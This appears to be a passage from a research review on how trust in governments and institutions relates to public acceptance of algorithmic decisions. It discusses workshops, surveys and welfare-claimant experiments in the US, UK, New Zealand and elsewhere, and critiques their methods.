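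The participants discussed three cases. In the first, a man on a newspaper's website sees advertisements for well-paid jobs, while a woman sees advertisements for low-wage work. In the second, a search engine's autocomplete suggestions portray Black men and children as criminals. In the third, a restaurant app leaves out businesses in high-crime neighbourhoods. After briefly discussing each case, participants spent ten minutes working out what they would do about it if they were in charge at a technology company.

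Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness but recognised it at once. They compared it to police stopping them for "driving while Black", shop staff following them around, and junk mail for predatory loans. One said there has always been a hierarchy and that "technology is just another wheel in that". Their long experience of discrimination gave them reason to expect more of it, so they could be uneasy without distrusting a particular company. That fits the idea that past mistreatment is a common cause of distrust in institutions and their algorithms.

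Yet some participants were upset because they had trusted the company. One had relied on Google as "my lifeline almost" and thought this might be why the search suggestions were even more offensive. Another expected great things from Google and didn't want a child to see such results there. These reactions suggest that existing distrust of institutions is only part of why people dislike their algorithms, since trusting Google seems to have made its suggestions more upsetting for these participants.

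Trust involves expecting a good outcome, so it may make people more comfortable with an algorithm at first but angrier if the outcome is bad. A parent who already expects the worst from a child protection agency has less trust to lose. Trust can also increase. One participant felt more confident about letting a son search the web unsupervised after the interviewer said that Google had banned advertisements for payday loans. But people were describing their feelings about Google on Google's premises, and nobody measured their trust before and after.

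The workshops also suggest that discomfort is a poor guide to unfairness. Participants were furious about insulting search suggestions, which anybody can see. Many were unconcerned about small statistical differences between groups, which they thought were natural and impossible to fix. "It sounds fine to me," one said. Woodruff and colleagues point out that small differences can add up across many decisions. An agency that relied on people's discomfort to find problems in a risk score could therefore miss some of the more harmful ones.

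Most participants trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones. However, many underestimated the scale of these systems and proposed that employees check the results by hand. They might have answered differently if they had known how much material the employees would have to read.

The researchers introduced the subject as "algorithmic discrimination", which probably encouraged participants to think of discrimination they had experienced. Because they invited no better-off people for comparison, the study can't show that marginalised groups react more strongly than others. None of its three main cases involved a government decision, although the discussion often moved beyond them.

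### One country, six algorithms

The New Zealand workshops covered a wider range of institutions. The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020) reports on workshops with 186 people in September and October 2020. The council, which advised the government, wanted to hear from people who are often subject to algorithms but rarely consulted about them. Participants included Māori and Pacific youth, blind and vision-impaired people, migrant and refugee women, young people who had been in care, and Māori health advocates known as Whānau Ora navigators.

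The researchers wrote six short stories based on real systems. In these stories, algorithms recommended films, filtered job applications, identified school leavers who might need support, assessed visa applicants, ranked patients on a waiting list, and scored prisoners for parole. Each story had a second part that introduced a further issue. In the health story, for example, the waiting list was adjusted to make it more equitable for Māori and Pacific patients.

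For each story, participants placed themselves on a "Comfort Board", a printed grid large enough to walk on. One side measured trust in the use of the algorithm and the other its perceived benefit, both from 1 to 7. Labels across the grid ran from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". Small groups then discussed what would make them more comfortable and sorted their suggestions into themes.

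The council found that trust in a system was "strongly linked" to trust in the organisation using it and to how well people thought the organisation performed. Many participants, particularly in the Māori, Pacific and vision-impaired groups, had very low trust when a government agency used an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. In *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa* (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024), one participant discussing the visa story trusted the computer to work through a checklist but doubted the decisions that went into it. A young person with experience of care cared less about what the school-leaver algorithm tested than about "what they're doing afterwards". People were uncomfortable even with an algorithm that worked as designed if they thought the help it led to was useless.

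Like the American parents, the Whānau Ora navigators complained that agencies record only what goes wrong. One had asked a welfare office whether it had data on how families fared after they stopped claiming benefits, but the office stopped collecting data when they left. An algorithm trained on such records would have little information about how families got out of difficulty, despite having plenty about the difficulty itself.

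Another participant said that people from communities that have distrusted the Crown for generations may lie to its officials, so the government's data about them will be wrong. Distrust would then make an algorithm less accurate as well as less popular. Its errors would give the community more reason for distrust, and a better model would not fix them while people still had reason to lie.

New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*, by two of the people who drafted the council's report, traces Māori distrust to colonisation and its continuing effects. It quotes West, Wilson and colleagues (2020), who see "no current incentive" for Māori to trust the systems that might use these algorithms, in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*. Māori experts also told the project that "trust" was a poor way to frame the question, because the word has no exact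 equivalent in the Māori language and trust isn't the main issue for Māori in dealings with a more powerful party.

Participants' comfort with algorithms evidently depended on the type of decision as well as the institution. Most could accept some uses, even by a government they had little reason to trust. They were fairly comfortable with simple tasks, and some welcomed anything that would speed up an overloaded immigration service. A Pacific youth leader said they would trust an algorithm with real-time data over a doctor, because doctors get tired and emotional.

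The strength of the link between trust and comfort is harder to judge, because the Comfort Board partly builds it in. Anyone who moves towards high trust and high benefit ends up in the area marked "comfortable", so the board can't show whether somebody might trust a system and still feel uneasy about it. Information was also deliberately left out of the stories "to elicit discomfort" and get people talking, according to Pham in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (23)*. That is a sensible way to collect people's concerns, but it makes the discomfort in the workshops weak evidence of how uncomfortable New Zealanders are in general. The council doesn't claim its sample was representative, and it held no workshops specifically for people in Auckland, the largest city, or in rural areas.

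### A crime map for police or for house-hunters

Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, let people in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, try an algorithm for themselves. They built a crime map like those police departments use, using public records of robberies, larcenies and car thefts between 2012 and 2017. From May to August 2019, they tested it with 60 people: 39 community members, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven police officers.

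The map uses kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded crime into a small hill centred on its address and adds the hills together. Hotspots appear where the total is high. A setting called the bandwidth sets the width of each hill. Wide hills merge into smooth, broad hotspots, while narrow ones show more local detail, so the same crimes can produce quite different maps.

Participants estimated the number of hotspots on three maps of increasing complexity. They then placed five circles, each covering the area that one patrol car could handle, and gave an interview. Community members tended to spread the circles across the city so that most neighbourhoods would get some police presence. Officers put them closer together, so that one car could quickly back up another, and asked for more circles. Many community members and technical participants changed the algorithm's settings to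 see what would happen. None of the officers did, and one said that such algorithms usually give a satisfactory result.

In most of the interviews, community members expressed distrust of the police, and they doubted the data because the police had collected them. They suspected that police would use the map to find where they could write the most tickets, and that extra patrols would record more crime, leading to even more patrols. One described officers stopping drivers in Black neighbourhoods for things they would overlook in the suburbs, and said that phone videos had contradicted police reports.

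One officer instead traced bias in the data to residents who call to report a "suspicious" person and can't say why. The officer took this to mean that the person was "walking while black", but the department has to respond anyway. So an algorithm could reproduce racial bias even if every officer behaved well, and a reform aimed only at officers would not remove it. Officers had doubts about algorithms too. One had never learned how an algorithm worked despite receiving its predictions, which sometimes contradicted what officers knew about the neighbourhood.

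Several community members nevertheless liked the map. They thought it could help people decide where to buy a house or send their children to school, and one would gladly have shared personal data to keep it up to date. Because the calculation is the same whether residents or police use the map, this is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that people judge an algorithm by who will use it and for what. It doesn't isolate distrust of the police, because the purpose changes along with the user, and home buyers can't send patrols to a neighborhood.

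Some participants said working with the map and seeing how police might allocate resources helped them develop trust. But they were using a research application whose settings they could change, and they might feel differently about a police map they could only read about.

The Milwaukee sample was also young, with 49 of the 60 participants aged 30 or under, and 21 were full-time students. "Community member" meant anyone without a technical or police background who answered an advertisement, so some participants may have had little contact with the police. The participants were less directly affected than the parents in the child welfare workshops.

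### From conversations to findings

Researchers usually code conversations like these, which means attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. Stapleton and colleagues created more than 1,000 labels from 10.5 hours of recordings, then published the themes they considered most relevant to their academic audience. In the Milwaukee study, two researchers coded the interviews and a third checked their work. This guards against one person's eccentric reading, but not against assumptions the whole team shares.

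Coding works well for finding people's reasons and the connections they draw between them. A questionnaire about trust in a risk score would probably not have revealed the argument that six open cases are evidence against the agency, or the suggestion that people lie to officials they distrust. Only one person needs to raise such a point for a researcher to be able to ask others about it.

Counting the people who raise a point is less informative. Ten participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops wanted the models to consider families' strengths, but the other 25 may have agreed silently, disagreed, or never thought about it. Comparing small groups is also risky. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, so at least three of the countries had only one workshop each. Any difference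 between the Finnish and German participants could simply reflect who attended.

A complaint is more persuasive when it comes up in separate studies, as the one about deficit-focused data did in the United States and New Zealand. But even these studies are not fully independent, because Chouldechova worked on both sets of child welfare workshops, and Toi Āria helped run both Brown and colleagues' workshops and the New Zealand ones.

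Causes are hard to establish from interviews and workshops. One parent told Stapleton and colleagues that she didn't trust the algorithm because its purpose was to surveil Black and brown people. That may well be a good reason, but we can't tell from it whether she would have trusted the same algorithm at another agency, or whether she disliked the idea first and found the reason afterwards. Brown and colleagues rely on explanations like hers when they say that distrust "contributes significantly" to low comfort. Their evidence supports the claim that affected people connect the two, but it can't be used to estimate how much more comfortable those people would be if they trusted the agency.

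## What surveys show about trust, group differences and acceptance

People in the workshops connected their distrust of an institution with their dislike of its algorithms. Surveys can show how common each attitude is and whether the same people hold both. Nearly 60 percent of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys. But many surveys measure what people think of algorithms and not how much they trust the institutions that use them, so they can show who objects but not whether distrust is the reason.

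### Who objects in Allegheny County

*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) asked residents of the county that runs the family screening tool about local governments' use of algorithms. In April 2021, the researchers emailed 7,982 people on a University of Pittsburgh registry of research volunteers. By early May, 1,566 had completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 19.6 percent. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample matched the county's adults in age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

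Only 8 percent of respondents said they knew of any algorithm that the city of Pittsburgh or the county used to make or help make decisions, and another 25 percent were unsure. When respondents saw a list of local algorithms, however, 52 percent had heard of the smart traffic lights and 29 percent of the predictive policing tool. Far fewer had heard of the other tools, which included child welfare screening, but only 34 percent had heard of nothing on the list. Many residents therefore knew about at least one of these systems but either didn't think of it as an algorithm or couldn't recall it without help.

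Nevertheless, 56 percent of respondents said that public algorithms had at least some impact on them. Since so few could think of one, many were probably answering from a general impression of algorithms rather than experience with a particular tool.

Approval depended heavily on the type of use. Seventy-one percent agreed that governments should use algorithms in transportation and 55 percent in public health, but only 37 percent agreed for criminal justice and 37 percent for social services. These differences may come from what the algorithms are used to do and have little to do with trust in particular agencies. Adjusting a traffic light to the flow of cars involves no decision about any one driver, whereas a risk score can contribute to a child's removal from home.

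Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to disagree strongly with these uses. For criminal justice, between 17 and 21 percent of the non-white groups strongly disagreed, compared with 7 percent of white respondents. For public housing, 11 to 15 percent of the non-white groups did, compared with 4 percent of white respondents. In every group, about four in five people or more didn't strongly disagree, so the survey doesn't show that non-white residents as a whole reject public algorithms.

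Distrust of the police, courts and welfare agencies may explain the gap, but the report includes no measure of general trust in local government, so the gap is only indirect evidence for that explanation. Non-white respondents were also 1.87 times as likely as white respondents to know about public algorithms, and people who had dealt with local government were 2.8 times as likely to know as people who hadn't. Some of those who objected may have seen how a risk score affected a relative. To test the role of distrust, the researchers would have needed to compare Black and white residents who trusted the county equally. If the gap were smaller between those residents, distrust would probably account for part of it.

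The survey comes closest to measuring trust in its questions about oversight. Over half of respondents disagreed that there was enough transparency and accountability around local algorithms, and 73 percent agreed that they were concerned about "black boxes" whose workings are largely unknown. The second figure is probably inflated, because the statement makes the practice sound bad and few people would say it doesn't concern them.

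### A racial gap that reverses

A 2018 national survey suggests that racial groups differ in more than their wariness of algorithms. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making* reported what Americans thought of four uses of algorithms, including a score to help decide whether to release a prisoner on parole. About 61 percent of Black respondents thought this score would be unfair to the people up for parole, compared with 49 percent of white and 38 percent of Hispanic respondents.

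Another was a personal finance score, which would combine many kinds of data about people's behaviour to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and other services. Among Black respondents, 45 percent thought the score would be fair to consumers, as did 47 percent of Hispanic respondents, compared with 25 percent of white respondents.

Distrust of the criminal justice system could explain why Black respondents were the most critical of the parole score. Trust in lenders does less to explain their relative approval of the finance score, since the Black participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops had compared unfair algorithms to predatory loans. Perhaps some people hoped that a score using more data would treat them better than an ordinary credit score. One respondent, a 32-year-old woman, gave the example of a person whose credit score had suffered during "a rough patch" but who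 now pays the bills. These explanations are guesswork without data on how much each respondent trusted courts and lenders. The answers are also eight years old, so they are weak evidence of how large these gaps are today.

### Fairer than a person

In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults and found that most assumed AI would be fairer than human decision-makers. This seems to contradict the American unease. Respondents explained their answers by mentioning the role of emotions, AI's reliance on data and calculation, and the influence of the people who program it.

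This is good evidence that suspicion of algorithms isn't universal and that many people see faults in human decisions too. But it doesn't show that the Dutch were comfortable with algorithms. The companion paper *In AI we trust?* found that people were generally concerned about the risks and had mixed opinions on whether automated decisions were fair and useful for society. When they judged specific decisions, they still often rated AI as highly as human experts, or higher.

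The Dutch and American answers are easier to reconcile because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked whether a program would be fair to the people it assessed, whereas Helberger and colleagues asked respondents to compare algorithms with humans. Somebody who thinks officials are very unfair and algorithms slightly less so would call the algorithms fairer, but might be uncomfortable with both.

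Helberger and colleagues also asked about professional decisions in general, without naming a sector, so respondents had no particular institution to distrust. They might have answered differently about an algorithm at the tax office. Araujo, de Vreese and colleagues had already published results from the survey in 2018, in *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World*, so the answers can't reflect most of what the Dutch public later learned about the childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

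### Trust and acceptance in the same people

More recent surveys have measured both trust in government and support for its use of AI among the same respondents. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) used online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration from 1 to 5, and their trust in government from 1 to 7. The analysis included the 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents who answered every relevant question.

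The researchers estimated how much support rises with each extra point of trust. Their basic model controls for age, sex, university education, trust in other people, willingness to take risks and political leaning. A fuller model adds three attitudes to AI: whether respondents are scared of it, think it has many benefits, and know how it can help them.

| Country and type of task | Extra support per point of trust, basic model | Extra support per point of trust, with AI attitudes added |
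|---|---|---|
| UK, simple | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| UK, complex | 0.096 | 0.040 (could be due to chance) |
| Japan, simple | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| Japan, complex | 0.086 | 0.061 |

People who trust their government more tend to be more favourable to its use of AI, but the link is modest. For simple tasks in the UK, the basic model predicts that a person with the highest possible trust would support AI about 0.8 points more than an otherwise similar person with the lowest, and few people differ that much in trust. Having a degree makes a difference of 0.45 points, about the same as a difference of three or four points in trust.

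Adding attitudes to AI cuts the British coefficients for trust by more than half. These smaller figures understate the effect of trust if trusting the government leads people to believe that AI is beneficial, because that belief is then one of the ways trust increases support. But if some people are simply optimistic about both governments and machines, the basic model attributes some of the effect of optimism to trust. The survey measured everything at the same time, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is true.

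Pickering and colleagues conclude that trust in government "consistently predicts" acceptance, but their own additional test gives reason for caution. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as support and looked at who supported AI for both simple and complex tasks. Trust in government did not reliably predict this support in either country, even in the basic model. Sorting people into supporters and everyone else loses information, so the test may have missed a weak link, but it should have detected a strong one.

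The questions were also vague about what the AI would do. One respondent could have imagined it scheduling appointments and another assessing benefit claims. Narrower questions might have produced a stronger link with trust, particularly among people who depend on the agency concerned. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society's summary of experiments with benefit claimants, describes acceptance of AI in welfare as closely linked to trust in government institutions.

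### A link between people but not between countries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked about AI for the first time in its 2025 survey on trust. Respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes: better-tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight, transparency and fair treatment. On average across member countries, 35 percent of people were confident of none of these and only 22 percent were confident of five or six, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

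The OECD then estimated which attitudes were associated with confidence in more of the outcomes, controlling for knowledge of AI, education, demographics and country. People who trusted the national government or the civil service were confident of more outcomes than people who didn't. The largest difference was for people who expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, who were confident of 0.75 more outcomes on average than otherwise similar people.

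That figure is hard to interpret because the regulation question gave artificial intelligence as its example. Someone who expects the government to regulate AI well will naturally expect it to use AI well. The model may also understate the role of general trust. It included many opinions about how the government performs, such as whether agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, and those opinions are usually part of trust in a government.

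Other results suggest that trust in government isn't the whole story:

- Trust is slightly higher among older people, but the share with no confidence in any of the six outcomes rises from 24 percent of people under 30 to 41 percent of those aged 50 or over.
- About 52 percent of people thought a public agency would use their data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32 percent were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. The questions aren't identical, since an honest agency can still be hacked, but the difference suggests that many people's trust in an agency doesn't fully carry over to its use of AI.
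- People who could explain AI to others were confident of 0.74 more outcomes than people who didn't know what it was. Nong and Platt had found no detectable effect of AI knowledge on American patients' trust in their health systems.

People who feel they may face discrimination were more sceptical than average, and 40 percent of them were not confident of any of the outcomes. They also trust government less. This fits the idea that bad treatment, or the expectation of it, makes people wary of both government and algorithms.

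More trusting people are more optimistic about AI, but countries with more trusting populations aren't consistently more optimistic. Confidence was low in countries as different as Norway, Ireland, Latvia and the United Kingdom, and relatively high in Korea and Switzerland. Countries also differ in how well their digital services work and in how people feel about technology, and these differences can outweigh differences in trust. So a government can't assume that the public will welcome its algorithms just because trust in its country is high.

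Which institution people trust also matters. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of Americans about regulating advanced AI. People who trusted government more were more supportive of regulation, including slowing development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive. So someone who trusts the government may be happy for it to use AI but also want it to restrain the companies that make AI, and could answer a general question about AI favourably or unfavourably.

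### Why trusting a chatbot is different

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) examined whether people who trust Chinese institutions more also trust Chinese AI more. Between February and April 2025, 405 people in mainland China rated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and its American rival ChatGPT on five-point scales. The researchers measured "cognitive trust", the belief that the chatbot is competent and reliable, and "affective trust", which is closer to an emotional bond. One of the questions on affective trust was whether people would share their emotional state with the chatbot.

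Institutional trust again had a clear but modest link to trust in the chatbot after controlling for the chatbot, age, gender and student status. The coefficient was 0.172 for cognitive trust and 0.154 for affective trust. Judging by the paper's other figures, these are the extra points of trust in a chatbot associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in institutional trust, which is about 0.77 points on its five-point scale.

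The researchers estimated cognitive trust in DeepSeek at 3.36 for people one standard deviation below the average in institutional trust and 3.81 for people one standard deviation above it. For ChatGPT, the estimates were 3.38 and 3.62. So people who trusted Chinese institutions more also trusted an American product more, even though access to it is restricted in China. A likely explanation is that some people are generally more trusting than others, or tend to choose higher numbers in surveys, since trust in the Chinese government can hardly have carried over to ChatGPT.

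The better evidence of carry-over is that trust rises more steeply for DeepSeek than for ChatGPT. The difference between the low and high groups was about 0.2 points larger for DeepSeek in cognitive trust and about 0.34 points larger in affective trust. Even this may be partly due to overlapping questions, because several of the institutional trust questions were about the government's handling of AI.

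The study also provides little evidence about algorithmic decision-making, because DeepSeek's users decide for themselves what to do with its answers, whereas an official decides what to do with a risk score. Someone could happily tell DeepSeek about their troubles and still object if a welfare office used it to judge their claim. All the participants had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, so people who had given up on such products or refused to use them were largely missing. The sample was also skewed towards students, whose average age was 19.

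### Who is missing from a representative sample

Surveys like these often claim to represent a whole population. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used surveys to study views of AI, and 14 of them claimed a representative sample. "Representative" usually means that the sample matches the population in a few characteristics, such as age and gender, through either recruitment or later weighting of the answers. This match doesn't guarantee that the members of a minority who answered are typical of that minority.

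Surveys can underestimate distrust within a minority when its distrustful members are less likely to respond. Suppose half the members of a minority trust public institutions and half don't. If 30 percent of the trusting half answer a survey but only 10 percent of the distrustful half do, three-quarters of the minority's respondents will be trusting. Weighting can restore the minority to its proper share of the sample by counting each respondent more heavily, but three-quarters of its answers will still come from trusting people.

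This worry is realistic because past mistreatment by researchers and racism in research institutions affect whether communities take part in studies, as Tahaei and colleagues point out. Everyone invited to the Allegheny survey had already agreed to be contacted for research. The registry also had no email address for about a fifth of its members, who tended to be older, African American and less educated. Lin and colleagues adjusted for those characteristics and acknowledged that a margin of error would not be appropriate for a sample of volunteers. They could not adjust for distrust of universities or county agencies, because nobody knows how common it is among the people who didn't answer.

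Survey figures for minorities can be badly wrong. Tahaei and colleagues cite British smoking surveys that were supposed to be nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1 percent and another at 6 percent, but there was no such discrepancy for the European majority. Comfort with algorithms is vaguer than smoking, so surveys could easily misjudge it too.

Surveys can also underrepresent affected communities because these aren't demographic groups. Researchers can weight a sample to reflect the proportion of Black women on low incomes, but that doesn't ensure the right proportion of mothers whom a child protection agency has investigated. A general survey may include only a few of these mothers, so their views will barely affect the total. The 37 percent approval for algorithms in social services in Allegheny County mostly reflects the opinions of people whom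 the screening tool will never score.

The wording of questions can also mislead. Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 papers did not report testing their materials before collecting data. In Allegheny County, how many people seemed to know about public algorithms depended greatly on whether they saw a list of examples. Testing the questions on residents beforehand might have shown what they thought "algorithm" meant.

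People missing from the surveys affect the link between trust and acceptance less predictably than they affect the overall figures. If those who refuse to take part distrust the government and also strongly dislike its algorithms, the true link may be stronger than the surveys suggest. If many of them would rather have a formula than an official decide their case, the link may be weaker.

### What the correlation leaves open

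Even a perfect sample would not show why trust and acceptance go together. The British result fits the idea that trust in the government carries over to algorithms, but it would look the same if algorithms had damaged that trust. That may have happened in 2020, when the UK used an algorithm to set students' exam grades and withdrew it after a public outcry. Past mistreatment by public agencies could also explain the result, since Pickering and colleagues did not control for people's dealings with those agencies.

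Nor does a modest coefficient prove that distrust matters little, since it could hide opposite reactions like those in Lee and Rich's interviews.

Surveys that follow the same people over time could help to separate these explanations, but they are rare. Almost all the studies that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed collected their data at a single point in time, and only one reported several rounds of a survey. Researchers can also vary what people learn about the government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) does this with 1,198 people, comparing human decision-making with several versions of AI use in tax, welfare and bail decisions. It measures trust in government as a possible result. The models in the surveys of the UK, Japan and the OECD countries include trust only as a possible cause, so any damage that algorithms had done to trust would appear as an effect of trust.

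## Experiments on who accepts algorithmic decisions

Surveys show that people who trust their government tend to be more favourable to its algorithms, but they can't show what would happen if the government or the algorithm changed. Experiments can help because researchers control what participants read and usually assign it at random. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be welfare claimants, though, so a difference between claimants and other people could still come from their income, health or past dealings with officials.

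### Faster decisions with more mistakes

AI could shorten the wait for welfare benefits, but it may also refuse more people who are entitled to them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how they would weigh speed against mistakes.

The researchers began in February 2022 with 987 Americans, a sample that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20 percent were claimants. Participants read that public servants take an average of eight weeks to decide an application, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. The researchers combined six speeds with six error rates to make 36 versions of the program. Participants rated each version from 0 (definitely a public servant)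 to 100 (definitely the AI program).

For the roughly half of participants who answered from their own perspective, a decision one week sooner made up for about 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections. In all 36 versions, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on average. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points and was largest when the AI was only a little faster and a little less accurate. Perhaps an AI that makes 30 percent more false rejections looks bad to everybody, so the two groups differ less.

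In September 2022, the researchers ran a similar study with 1,462 people in the UK, 48 percent of whom claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. The AI cut a four-week wait by up to three weeks but made up to 20 percent more false rejections. British participants accepted about 5 percentage points of extra false rejections for each week saved, twice as many as the Americans. One reason may be that the Americans' wait was eight weeks, so each week saved was a smaller share of it. Claimants were again less willing to let the AI decide, by 5.7 points.

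These exchange rates describe how people balance speed against mistakes, but not whether they want the AI at all. When the British participants considered an AI as fast and accurate as public servants, their average rating was 45.4, slightly favoring the public servants. Neither study offered an AI that made fewer mistakes, so we can't tell whether claimants would welcome one.

Participants could also interpret the error rates in different ways. They read how many more false rejections the AI would make than public servants, but apparently not how many public servants make. If public servants wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 valid claims, "30 percent more" could mean that the AI would wrongly refuse 13 or 40.

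### What an average hides

An agency that wanted to follow public opinion might survey a representative sample and design its AI to suit the average answer. Suppose that non-claimants rate a program at 50 and claimants rate it 5.9 points lower, at 44.1. If 20 percent of the sample are claimants, the average is:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 44.1 = 48.8

This average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' rating but 4.7 points above the claimants'. If the agency relied on it, its estimate would be about four times as far off for the people whose claims it decides as for everyone else. The error for claimants grows as their share of the sample shrinks. If only 5 percent of the sample were claimants, the average would be 0.3 points below the non-claimants' rating and 5.6 points above the claimants'.

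But the gap between the groups is small compared with the differences among individuals. In the British study, when the AI and public servants performed equally well, the standard deviation of the ratings was 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the groups. If ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be more willing to use the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 44 percent of the time, so being a claimant is a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

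The numbers also don't show how much weight claimants' views should get. Taxpayers pay for the system, so they have some claim to a say in it. But a false rejection harms the claimant far more than it harms any taxpayer, which is a reason to give claimants' views more weight than their share of the population would.

### Guessing what claimants think

The remaining participants in both studies had to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants imagined applying for a benefit, and claimants imagined being a taxpayer whose neighbour was applying.

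American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points. The real gap between the two groups was 5.9 points, so they had in effect predicted no gap. British non-claimants earned an extra three pence for each prediction within five points of the claimants' average, but they still overestimated it by 4.2 points and anticipated only about a quarter of the real gap. Those who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at predicting.

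Claimants did better in the UK, where they underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, an error small enough to be due to chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results support this, but the American ones are less clear. American claimants were off by 4.8 points, not much less than the non-claimants' 6.4, and only 95 American claimants made predictions.

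The predictions also indicate that the wording of the questions explains little of the gap between claimants and non-claimants. Claimants who answered for themselves read about their own application, whereas non-claimants read about the application of someone else in their city. People might be more cautious about their own money, which alone could have produced the gap. But non-claimants who imagined making an application gave almost the same ratings as those who considered somebody else's. Something about being a claimant seems to matter, and non-claimants don't pick it up by imagining themselves in that position.

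This is a problem even for well-meaning officials and campaigners who speak on claimants' behalf. It is one reason Dong and colleagues recommend involving claimants in designing these systems.

### Claimants care less about speed

In December 2024, the researchers changed their method and asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to each choose between two AI programs 30 times. They told participants that public servants take 40 working days and wrongly reject 30 percent of applications, which removed the earlier ambiguity. A program with a 10 percent shorter wait and 10 percent more false rejections would take 36 days and wrongly reject 33 percent.

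This design is called a conjoint experiment. Two features of the programs vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a program.

| Compared with public servants | Change in claimants' chance of choosing the program | Change in non-claimants' chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter wait | +1 point | +6 points |
| 50% shorter wait | +11 points | +19 points |
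| 10% more false rejections | −12 points | −11 points |
| 50% more false rejections | −58 points | −64 points |

Claimants and non-claimants both cared much more about accuracy than speed. They differed mainly on speed, which claimants gave about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Claimants also gave accuracy about 9 percent less weight.

Claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did, which seems strange because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. Claimants may also doubt that a faster decision would mean a faster payment, which would be a kind of distrust. The experiment can't test either idea, because the programs differed only in speed and accuracy. It also can't show that claimants dislike AI, because participants had to choose one of the two programs.

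The conjoint study gives less support to the idea that claimants judge the other group better, because each group made one large mistake. Non-claimants overestimated the importance of speed to claimants by 8.2 points and of accuracy by 4.9 points. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well but underestimated the importance of accuracy by 8.0 points. The non-claimants' mistake about speed is probably more serious for an agency, because faster decisions are the main benefit such systems are meant to bring claimants.

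### When the AI changes trust in the government

For each version of the AI, the British participants also rated how their trust in the government would change if it replaced some public servants with that version, from 0 (decrease a lot) to 100 (increase a lot). These ratings were closely related to their willingness to let the AI decide, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

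The Max Planck Society's summary mentions this close link between acceptance and trust. The study measured whether people expected the AI to raise or lower their trust in the government, not how much they trusted it beforehand. A claimant who trusts the government completely and one who hardly trusts it at all could both say that a careless AI would lower their trust a little. The result therefore doesn't show that people reject the AI because they already distrust the government.

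The correlation is also unsurprising because participants answered the two questions consecutively about the same program, so a program with many false rejections would tend to get low ratings on both. In both groups, expected changes in trust were more closely related to accuracy than to speed. A government that worries about its reputation should therefore probably reduce false rejections before trying to shorten the wait.

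*Artificial Intelligence in Government* offers stronger evidence that an algorithm can change trust in the institution that uses it, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read. Each British participant read one description about tax, one about welfare and one about bail. Some descriptions covered only human officials. Others presented AI that did routine work and brought clear benefits. The rest presented the same benefits but added one of three warnings: that the government could become dependent on the AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that nobody could properly assess how it reached them.

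Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The warnings increased this feeling of lost control much more. It averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials and about 5.4 among those who read any of the warnings. Those who read a warning also trusted government less on average than people who read about human officials, even though they had read about the benefits too, and between 66 and 71 percent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

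Learning about an algorithm can raise or lower trust in a government, depending on what people learn. The rise may partly reflect how trust was measured, since one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would improve its services. The fall is harder to interpret because nobody read a warning about human officials, whose decisions can also be difficult to understand or challenge. Such a warning might have lowered trust just as much.

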